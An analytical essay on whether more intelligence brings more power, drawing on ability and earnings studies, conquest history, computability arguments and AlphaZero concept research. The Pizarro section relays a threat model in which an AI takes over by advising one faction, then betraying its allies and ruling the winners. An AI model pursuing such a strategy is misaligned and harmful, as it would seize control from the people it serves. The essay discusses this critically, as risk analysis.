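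More ability still seems to help at this level. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) examined whether differences in ability within the top 1% at age 13 predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure twenty years later. A more recent review, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, concludes that there appears to be no threshold beyond which more aptitude stops mattering for a wide range of life outcomes.

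Such studies tend to understate the effect of ability, because everyone in them has a lot of it. Statisticians call this range restriction. If a straight-line relation between ability and success has a correlation of $r$ in the whole population, its correlation in a group selected for ability is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of ability in the group divided by the spread in the population. Most of the people in the top 1% of a bell curve are close to its lower edge, so $u$ is only about 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 in the population then falls to about 0.17 in the group, although ability has exactly the same effect on each person as before.

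The follow-ups also do not measure how much power people could have won, because they count what people achieved in the lives they chose. A gifted girl who becomes a number theorist has not tried to become prime minister, so her career does not show whether she could have.

### Chief executives and their test scores

Sweden used to conscript nearly all its young men and test them at 18, so researchers can compare the men who reached the top with the rest. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The army had measured their reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

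The typical head of a company with assets of more than $1.3 billion had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, so around 220,000 men in the sample scored higher than he did. He had done better than 92% of men in the interview, was taller than 74% and was paid more than 99.9%. By Adams and colleagues' weights for cognitive score, interview score and height, an extra centimetre of height helped a man's chances of running a company about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

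Large-company heads earned about 12 times as much as men in ordinary occupations, and still 9.7 times as much after allowing for all three traits. Career choice explains only part of this. A third of the men with a better combination of traits than the typical large-company head had gone into management, and these lower-level managers outnumbered the men at the top by more than 100 to one. But there were so few top jobs that most able managers would have missed out under any method of selection. Pay and company size also rose steadily with the traits. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are not enough.

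In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use similar figures to argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns in leadership. Their figures come from research by Dal Bó and others, whose *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) covers every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden. The test scores run from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average.

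| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |

Barak and Edelman point out that jobs that involve long-term decisions about many people pay better but have lower average scores. They think this is because the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict events beyond a certain horizon, so a mind that could plan much further ahead would gain little. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and think that people with AI tools could compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

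A simpler explanation for the table is that medical schools select people with high marks, while voters and company boards also look for other things. The scores show who gets a job but give little indication of how much better a cleverer person would do it. Barak and Edelman may be right about chaos, but these figures are weak evidence for their claim.

### Whether ability levels off at the top

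Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that among 59,000 Swedish men, the better paid had clearly higher cognitive test scores overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, the average score stopped rising and stayed about one standard deviation above the mean, roughly an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University's (2023) account of the study says that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

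The researchers attribute very high success more to family background and early advantages than to ability. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), luck probably also plays a major role, and the results cover only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden.

The plateau does not appear in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used very similar conscription records and found nearly the same curve as in Sweden for the lower 90% of earners. Above that point the Finnish curve became steeper. Men in the top 1% of earnings scored on average at the 80th percentile, 12 points higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö considers whether the countries separate wages from investment income differently, or whether Sweden's future top earners made less effort on the test, but he finds neither explanation convincing and calls the difference a mystery.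 His paper is a first draft, but it makes the Swedish plateau a weak basis for a general law.

In both countries, people at the top of business or the income scale are usually clever, but many people with less money and authority are cleverer.

### Pizarro and the Inca

Conquest provides the opposite case, a huge difference in power without any known difference in native ability. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire, which had perhaps ten million people, with 168 Spanish soldiers. Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, tells the story as an example for AI:

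1. An epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother.
2. Pizarro said that he came in peace and got a meeting. His men then ambushed the emperor's retinue with guns and took him hostage. The Inca forces nearby drew back, probably because the weapons were new to them and an attack might have cost Atahualpa his life.
3. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. Then he killed him, allied himself with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.
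4. The Spanish ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.
5. Spanish control was complete only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Guns, steel and horses gave the Spanish a real advantage in battle, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He asks what would have happened if Hernán Cortés, who had conquered the Aztecs of Mexico a decade earlier, had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and gone home. They probably would not have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that experience made the difference. The Spanish had conquered foreign peoples before, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's method of seizing the emperor, while Atahualpa had never faced anything like it.

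His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had taken key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo argues against the idea that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region without a large advantage in technology, with little knowledge of the place, and while its members are fighting each other. An AI might do this by advising one group of people in a war against another and ending up in charge of the winners.

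The usual objection is that smallpox killed vast numbers of people in the Americas, and one reader argues that the conquerors met societies already collapsing. Kokotajlo fairly replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital after Cortés had already seized the emperor and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. This answer is weaker for Peru, where the epidemic came first and probably caused the civil war by killing the previous emperor. Kokotajlo then relies on Albuquerque, who had no help from disease. But Albuquerque took ports rather than empires and had more support from home.

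Another objection is that Cortés's local allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so the Spanish made up roughly 1% of his army. Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasise the role of these allies and how long much of the region stayed outside Spanish control. On this account, the empire's discontented subjects and neighbours defeated it, and the Spanish took over afterwards. This makes the Spanish look much less formidable as soldiers, but the precedent is still worrying, since gaining allies and later betraying them is what Kokotajlo fears from an AI.

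Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian, and that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The weakest part of his argument is the step from experience to intelligence. He attributes the Spanish advantage to experience, and only suggests that superior intelligence might substitute for it in an AI that has never taken over anything. So although the conquests are good evidence that a small group can win from a very weak position, they give little support to the claim that greater intelligence makes it win.

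### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) collects cases in which capable, well-equipped European explorers died in places where local people had lived for generations. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two expedition ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, although Inuit families lived in the same region by hunting seals and building snow houses. Half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island. He learned from the Inuit how to dress, travel and build, and his crew survived.

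In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people showed them how to eat nardoo, a fern that is poisonous without the right preparation. The explorers made their own flour from it but apparently skipped some of the steps. They ate plenty of it but grew weaker, and both died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

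These men had good brains and a strong reason to use them, but they lacked local knowledge. Cortés was a stranger too, but he had allies who could feed and guide his men.

### From village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then places the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, followed by a long empty stretch. Many people instead picture the village idiot and Einstein near opposite ends. The two men's brains are nearly identical in design, so the difference between them must be small compared with the whole range of possible minds. Bostrom uses a version of Yudkowsky's scale to argue that AI could pass through the human range very quickly, so that it might seem to go from stupid to brilliant almost overnight.

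Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this inference is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If a car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, an afternoon's work will make it fast, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Someone who is building a first car from nothing, and has just got it to two miles an hour, may need two centuries to make it that fast.

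If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, the cleverest people are better copies of a design that everybody shares. Evolution would keep producing this variation no matter how hard the design itself was to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet machines matched the intelligence of the dead long ago and did not immediately catch up with the living.

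Her argument also weakens the inference from the scale that small changes to a mind can produce enormous gains. Removing one part can stop a car, but adding one part to a working car will rarely make it ten times as fast. However, her argument doesn't show that other designs couldn't surpass the best human copy.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a short distance on the scale does not indicate how long it takes to cover. One reader replied that any sensible measure of distance between minds should have some relation to the time needed to get from one to the other.

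The time machines have taken to get from a human beginner's level to an expert's varies greatly by task. Chess programs could beat beginners by the early 1960s, and Deep Blue beat the world champion about 35 years later, in 1997. Go programs took roughly 30 years to get from a beginner's level in the 1980s to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Labelling photographs took only about two years. In the ImageNet contest, the best program of 2013 had an error rate of roughly 12%, about the same as a person with a little practice, and by 2015 programs had fallen below the 5% of a well-practised person.

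One likely reason is that the human range is wider at some tasks than at others. Nearly everyone can recognise a dog, so people bunch together near the top, while a chess champion beats a beginner practically every time. Placing all humans on one spot may be accurate for their brains, but not for their chess ability. The choice of start and end points also matters. A reader of the *Critique* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a single system often goes from very bad to very good during a few days of training. He says this hardly matters for the speed of progress, and that the important question is how much better the finished system is than the one before it.

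### Extrapolating beyond people

The most intelligent person alive has one brain and one lifetime, needs sleep, and cannot make copies of herself. The gap between any two people is far smaller than the gap between a single expert and the superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues have in mind. If all humans sit close together on the scale of possible minds, then every study of human ability is subject to range restriction. The relation between intelligence and power is weak among Swedish men but could be strong over a wider range, just as the relation within the top 1% looks weaker than the one across the population. It could also be weak at every level of intelligence, as Barak and Edelman expect, and data on humans cannot show which is true.

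There is little sign that anything within the human range would pass the jump test. Swedish chief executives' pay rises almost in a straight line with their traits, and the Finnish curve steepens gradually. The studies of gifted children find no threshold where more ability starts or stops making a difference.

Pizarro's conquest comes close to passing the outcome test, although his allies make it hard to say how large his material disadvantage was. It also passes the new-tasks test in a sense, because the Inca could not have made guns or crossed the Atlantic in the time they had. The gap between two peoples with equal minds can therefore meet the definition of a difference in kind if one of them has inherited the right knowledge. When an AI system beats people from a weak position, the victory alone will not show that it has a different kind of mind.

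The Spanish conquest of the Inca does not show a difference in kind, if the test is whether one side could understand the other. The Inca concluded early on that the Spanish were ordinary men, and Atahualpa could easily have understood Pizarro's plan if someone had explained it to him. By 1536, four years after Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa, Manco Inca had learned enough about the Spanish to escape from them and besiege them in Cuzco.

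## Running a computer program by hand

Atahualpa could have followed Pizarro's plan because both men had human brains. According to one argument, a person could in principle follow the thinking of any mind, however differently it is built. A computer program is a list of simple steps, and someone with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry them out. If an artificial mind is a program, a person can do everything it does, only more slowly. Any gap above the human level would then be a difference in speed and memory, which are matters of degree.

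This argument is the strongest against a second leap like the one from apes to humans. It combines a well-established result about computers with a much bolder conjecture about understanding, and people who use it often don't distinguish the two.

### Turing machines

In 1936 Alan Turing set out to define what a person can calculate by following rules. He imagined a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine is in one of a few internal states. The rule for that state and the current symbol determines what to write in the square, which way to move, and which state comes next.

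Two rules are enough to add one to a binary number. Starting from the right-hand end, the machine changes each 1 to a 0 and moves left. When it reaches a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). Longer tables of rules can multiply, sort names or play chess.

Turing also proved that one machine can imitate all the others. A table of rules is text, so it can go on the tape with the data, and a suitable machine, called universal, can look up each rule and apply it. Apart from limits on memory or paper, ordinary computers are universal, and so is a clerk who looks up and applies the rules. Nobody has found a method of calculation that a universal machine cannot imitate. Genewein and colleagues point out that any universal machine can run another's programs using an interpreter of fixed length, although this takes extra time.

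Even very simple systems can be universal. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, can run any program if the grid is large enough. Few people would call that grid a mathematician's intellectual equal, so being able to run any program cannot be enough to make two minds equal.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, makes a bolder claim. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. In his view, an artificial general intelligence would be one too, with the same range. In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to defend this, and Deutsch gave one reason about hardware and another about software.

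Deutsch holds that the brain's only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He applies the same reasoning to thoughts that might require a special organ. If a person were born without the part of the brain responsible for love or mathematical insight, a device that computed the same signals could replace it.

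On software, Deutsch disagrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that aliens might grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies in his book that this amounts to belief in the supernatural, because it assumes a realm that only higher beings can explain. He admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. But he argues that anyone who proposes a limit should be able to explain why it exists, as mathematicians can when they prove that a question has no answer.

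That is a good reason not to assume a limit, but neither it nor Turing's result shows that there isn't one. A pocket calculator with enough memory could run any program, but nobody expects it to explain anything. Deutsch distinguishes the two kinds of universality. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, so in his view apes have good enough hardware but lack the program. When Patel described a cat that worked out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated inherited program, not to creativity.

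Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that would widen the difference between the two kinds of universality. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, a machine could run every program and still not be an explainer. Deutsch disagrees that machines are limited in this way. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker summarises Deutsch's position that artificial general intelligence must be possible because computational universality implies it.

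### Three thousand years for one token

Suppose a language model uses 49 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 100 billion operations. For someone who does one a second and never sleeps, a single token takes

$$\frac{10^{11}\ \text{operations}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 3{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

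At one operation a second, a clerk who began when people invented writing would still be on the second token. A short answer of 500 tokens would take about 1.6 million years, while a computer that produces 50 tokens a second finishes it in ten seconds. The clerk's assumed speed is generous, since most people need minutes to multiply two long decimals. The parameters would fill 49 million pages at a thousand per page. A clerk who made one mistake in every million steps would make 100,000 mistakes in the first token.

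The clerk could do every step of the calculation, just as anyone with a teaspoon could dig out each spoonful of a railway tunnel under the sea. But no lone person could realistically finish either job, so the gap between the clerk and the model passes the new-tasks test.

Deutsch would use a computer rather than a pencil. But if a person runs the model on a computer, the computer does the work and the person waits for the answer. Extra hardware inside the brain would be a better reply, because the person would still be doing the thinking. Patel doubts that people can expand their speed and memory so easily, and for now nobody can buy such an implant. A person who had one might keep up with a machine, but this would not help people who had to deal with the machine before implants were available.

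Running the program would not make the clerk understand it either. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think he speaks the language, although he doesn't know a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His critics usually reply that the man, the book and the room together understand Chinese. On either view the man himself does not, and the clerk is in the same position. If the 500 tokens explain inflation well, the clerk can learn from reading them, but so can someone who did none of the sums.

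### Computable but out of reach

Computability theory is about whether a calculation ever ends, while complexity theory is about how many steps it takes and how fast that number grows with the size of the problem. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Deutsch concedes that many cases of it would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve.

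With $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ possible round trips. A better method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, works out the best way through each small group of cities and reuses it for larger groups. It takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps. Here is how long each method needs if a computer does a billion steps a second and a person does one:

| Cities | Trying every route, by computer | Held and Karp's method, by computer | Held and Karp's method, by hand |
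|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 28 hours |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 0.4 seconds | 13 years |
| 30 | 140 trillion years | 16 minutes | 31,000 years |

In the last two columns, the computer is always exactly a billion times faster than the person. With ten cities, the person can still finish by the next evening. With thirty, the computer finishes in the length of a tea break, while the person would need longer than the history of farming. The difference in amount has made the task practically impossible for the person, even though neither method of thought has changed.

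This also produces a kind of jump. If the answer is due within an hour, a computer that gets steadily faster will fail at thirty cities for years and then succeed. But any deadline has this effect on any worker, so such a jump is poor evidence of a new kind of mind.

Exponential growth in computation limits fast machines too. If a computer tries every route, making it a million times faster raises the number of cities it can handle in two years from 20 to only 24. Held and Karp's idea helps far more, cutting a calculation from 140 trillion years to 16 minutes on the original computer. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that, for search in general, more computing power alone fails at nearly every problem except toy ones, and that most breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly. They add that complexity limits often describe the worst case, while approximate answers may be good enough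 and take little computation.

A mind that finds better methods could have an advantage that no realistic increase in speed would match. Better methods are also easier to share than speed, since anyone can now learn Held and Karp's algorithm. It would take experiments to find out how far people could learn the methods of a much more capable machine.

### Hassabis, Musk and LeCun

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public dispute in December 2025 between LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun had said on a podcast that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He described brains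 as approximate Turing machines, and said that such a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. Elon Musk said Hassabis was right, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) answered both men in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They are not convinced that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They also argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

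The sliver is tiny. A rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of just ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 cases to cover, so there are $2^{1024}$ such rules, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. But any machine that anyone could build would also be limited to a tiny sliver, and nearly all of those rules are useless. The calculation shows that people are not universal, but not that an AI would be better off. Hassabis had also accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests.

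Particular tasks are more informative than the total. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes several examples from LeCun and from the AI researcher François Chollet. People find it very hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are fairly good at seeing the shortest route through a set of points, but at finding the longest one they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. LeCun imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnecting the fibres in a scrambled but fixed order. No information is lost, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain is wired to compare neighbouring points.

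Pencil and paper are enough to do the multiplication, and anyone can use them to apply the farthest-point rule. They would not help the child see. Writing makes up for limited memory when people can break a task into steps, but not when the brain has to do the task all at once.

Finding a new idea may fall between these cases. Someone who wants to know how fifty facts are related can write them all down, but still has to notice which ones belong together. Checking all 1,225 pairs at twenty seconds each takes about seven hours. Checking every group of three takes nearly three working weeks, and every group of four about seven months. A mind that could hold all fifty facts at once could skip the search. People avoid most of this checking by guessing where to look and by combining several facts under one concept, but this only works if they guess well or already have the concept.

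Hassabis is probably right about what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory. But the new-tasks test allows only realistic amounts of both, so the limits that Goldfeder and colleagues describe are the relevant ones.

### People who never learn a subject

Patel challenged Deutsch's claim that humans are universal explainers by pointing to differences among people. In a national survey of adult literacy, between 21% and 24% of Americans were at the lowest level, which Patel describes as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked how the claim could be true if such people could not explain quantum computing.

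Deutsch replied that the cause had to be software, because hardware could not be the cause in so large a share of the population. By software he means everything a person has learned and wants, as well as inborn tendencies that can change. He cited Brett Hall, who promotes his ideas and says he would like to speak Mandarin. Hall will never want it enough to learn it, but nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak, because they were forced to migrate. He thinks people who cannot read a licence are in a similar position and would have to learn a whole culture, not just a skill.

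Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he said is what one would expect from the same person taking the test on different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If this treatment depended on the child's appearance, it would be similar for both twins. Patel objected that adoptive parents would all have to be responding to a trait that researchers have failed to find. Deutsch replied that parents could respond to it without knowing it.

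Deutsch's answer works well for literacy. Two centuries ago most of the world's adults could not read, and schools changed that without changing anyone's genes. His answer about twins is much weaker because it relies on an unknown cause, which could account for any result. Deutsch rejects this kind of explanation when others propose unknown limits to human understanding.

He could give up the point about twins and keep his theory, since he already allows that brains have limited speed and memory. Some universal explainers would then die before they understood quantum computing. But a machine could have the same sort of advantage in speed and memory over the best human physicists, so the theory would no longer rule out the gap it was meant to rule out. Hall can't make the same concession because, according to *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode about the dispute, he holds that universality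 implies that all people have an equal capacity to learn.

### Speed, memory and copies

If speed and memory are the only things that separate minds, it matters how large these differences can become. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power:

- They take in and give out information quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
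- They can think faster, or along more lines at once.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause and restart the copies.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, without having to teach each other.

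Genewein and colleagues then imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than they would today. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step change, even though no single system would exceed human level. A company could also run twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work.

The argument is strongest for work that divides easily, such as checking a million contracts. Other projects contain some thinking that has to happen in order, because each step depends on the one before, and some waiting for experiments. The total time is then roughly

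$$T = w + \frac{s + d/N}{k}$$

where $w$ is the waiting time, $s$ the thinking that has to happen in order, $d$ the thinking that workers can divide among themselves, $N$ the number of workers, and $k$ their speed compared with a person's. Take an invented project with 2 years of waiting, 8 of thinking in order and 90 of divisible thinking:

| Workers | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One person | 100 years |
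| 1,000 people | 10.1 years |
| A million copies at human speed | 10 years |
| A million copies at 100 times human speed | 2.1 years |

Adding more people to a group of a thousand brings almost no further benefit. Greater speed removes most of the remaining thinking time, but neither speed nor more people can shorten the experiments. Genewein and colleagues accept this last limit because chemical reactions and biological processes run at their own pace.

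Humanity has enough people to match much of what copying offers, but speed is harder to match. If a problem needed 800 years of sequential thinking, people would have to pass it down through generations, with each newcomer learning what the last one knew. A system a hundred times faster could finish in eight years. Such a problem would pass the new-tasks test against all of humanity, even though a person could have each of the thoughts involved. Nobody knows how many important problems are like this.

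If eight billion people shared the operations for one token of the language model in the earlier example, each person would do about twelve. But the model's layers must be computed in order, because each needs the results of the one before. If there are 60 layers, and it takes an hour to collect everyone's results and send them out again, a token takes 60 hours and the 500-token answer about three and a half years. Nearly all of that time is spent collecting and sending out results. Digital minds would lose much less time to communication. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an artificial chief executive could talk to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management.

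Some problems are hard to divide among copies because they depend on a single idea. If each copy has an independent chance $q$ of finding it, the chance that at least one of $N$ copies succeeds is $1-(1-q)^N$. With one chance in a thousand and 5,000 copies, this is more than 99%, although somebody must still recognise the right answer. If no copy can have the idea, adding more copies doesn't help. Identical copies may also fail for the same reason, so their chances are not fully independent. Human groups benefit because their members know and notice different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of near-identical models can benefit in the same way.

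Output can also be too large for people to understand. Suppose a million copies each write one page an hour, and every page is clear to an ordinary reader. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read a single hour's output. People would have to rely on summaries, and they could not check most of what the summaries left out.

Some people have concluded from universality that superintelligence is not a special danger. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* credits Deutsch's work with changing its writer's mind after about a decade of being convinced that AI was humanity's greatest threat. Deutsch believes that artificial general intelligences will pose no greater risk than humans, according to the introduction to *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, another interview. But having the same range of possible thoughts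 doesn't imply posing the same risk, because a difference of degree can be dangerous too.

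## AlphaZero's ideas and machine-made proofs

If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything, they should be able to learn whatever a stronger machine has worked out. Researchers have tried this with chess, where machines have outplayed every human for decades. In 2026 mathematicians had to try it with hundreds of machine-made proofs, a few of them too long for anyone to read.

### Concepts inside a chess program

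AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, so its abstractions and ours overlap.

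In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. A revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. In the layer that mattered most for the study the list has 16,384 entries, so a position is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in this space. The further a position lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. They looked for directions that nobody had named:

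1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. An idea that separates the two probably emerged late in training and is fairly advanced.
2. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it preferred and several worse lines.
3. They then looked for a direction along which the preferred line scores at least as high as a worse one after every move.

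In symbols, the last step is

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

where $v$ is the direction, $z_t^{+}$ is the network's list of numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the same for a worse line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the total size of the entries in $v$, leaves most of them at zero and so keeps the concept simple. (In practice the condition also needs a margin, since a $v$ made up entirely of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.) For a concept that the plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way.

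This produced many useless directions, some of which stood for familiar ideas while others fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

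The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. AlphaZero's positions spread over 8,269 independent directions and the human positions over 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

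### Four grandmasters

The participants were Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

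| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for a total gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts with this pattern of rises and falls. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

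A likelier possibility is that the grandmasters learned something more general than the concepts. The study had no control group, since all four players saw AlphaZero's solutions to the puzzles. The researchers had compared concept examples with random ones when they trained the network, but they did not do this with people. A player who has just seen a dozen strange answers may start to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they think it is smaller for top players, who look for such moves anyway. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people.

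In a puzzle on one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only lasting difference was that Black's pawn had moved. Several moves later, this weakness allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves on this concept in the first round and two out of four in the last. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked.

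Another concept involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and a wrong one after it. Even with the right move, the grandmaster left out some of AlphaZero's follow-up, so matching the program's choice doesn't prove that a player understands the plan.

The study shows that some of AlphaZero's new ideas are probably within human reach, at least for the best players in the world. It can't show that all of them are, because the researchers kept only ideas that another network could learn from examples and that a single direction could represent. (Nor does the 97.6% estimate how much lies beyond people, since many of the rejected directions may have been familiar or useless.)

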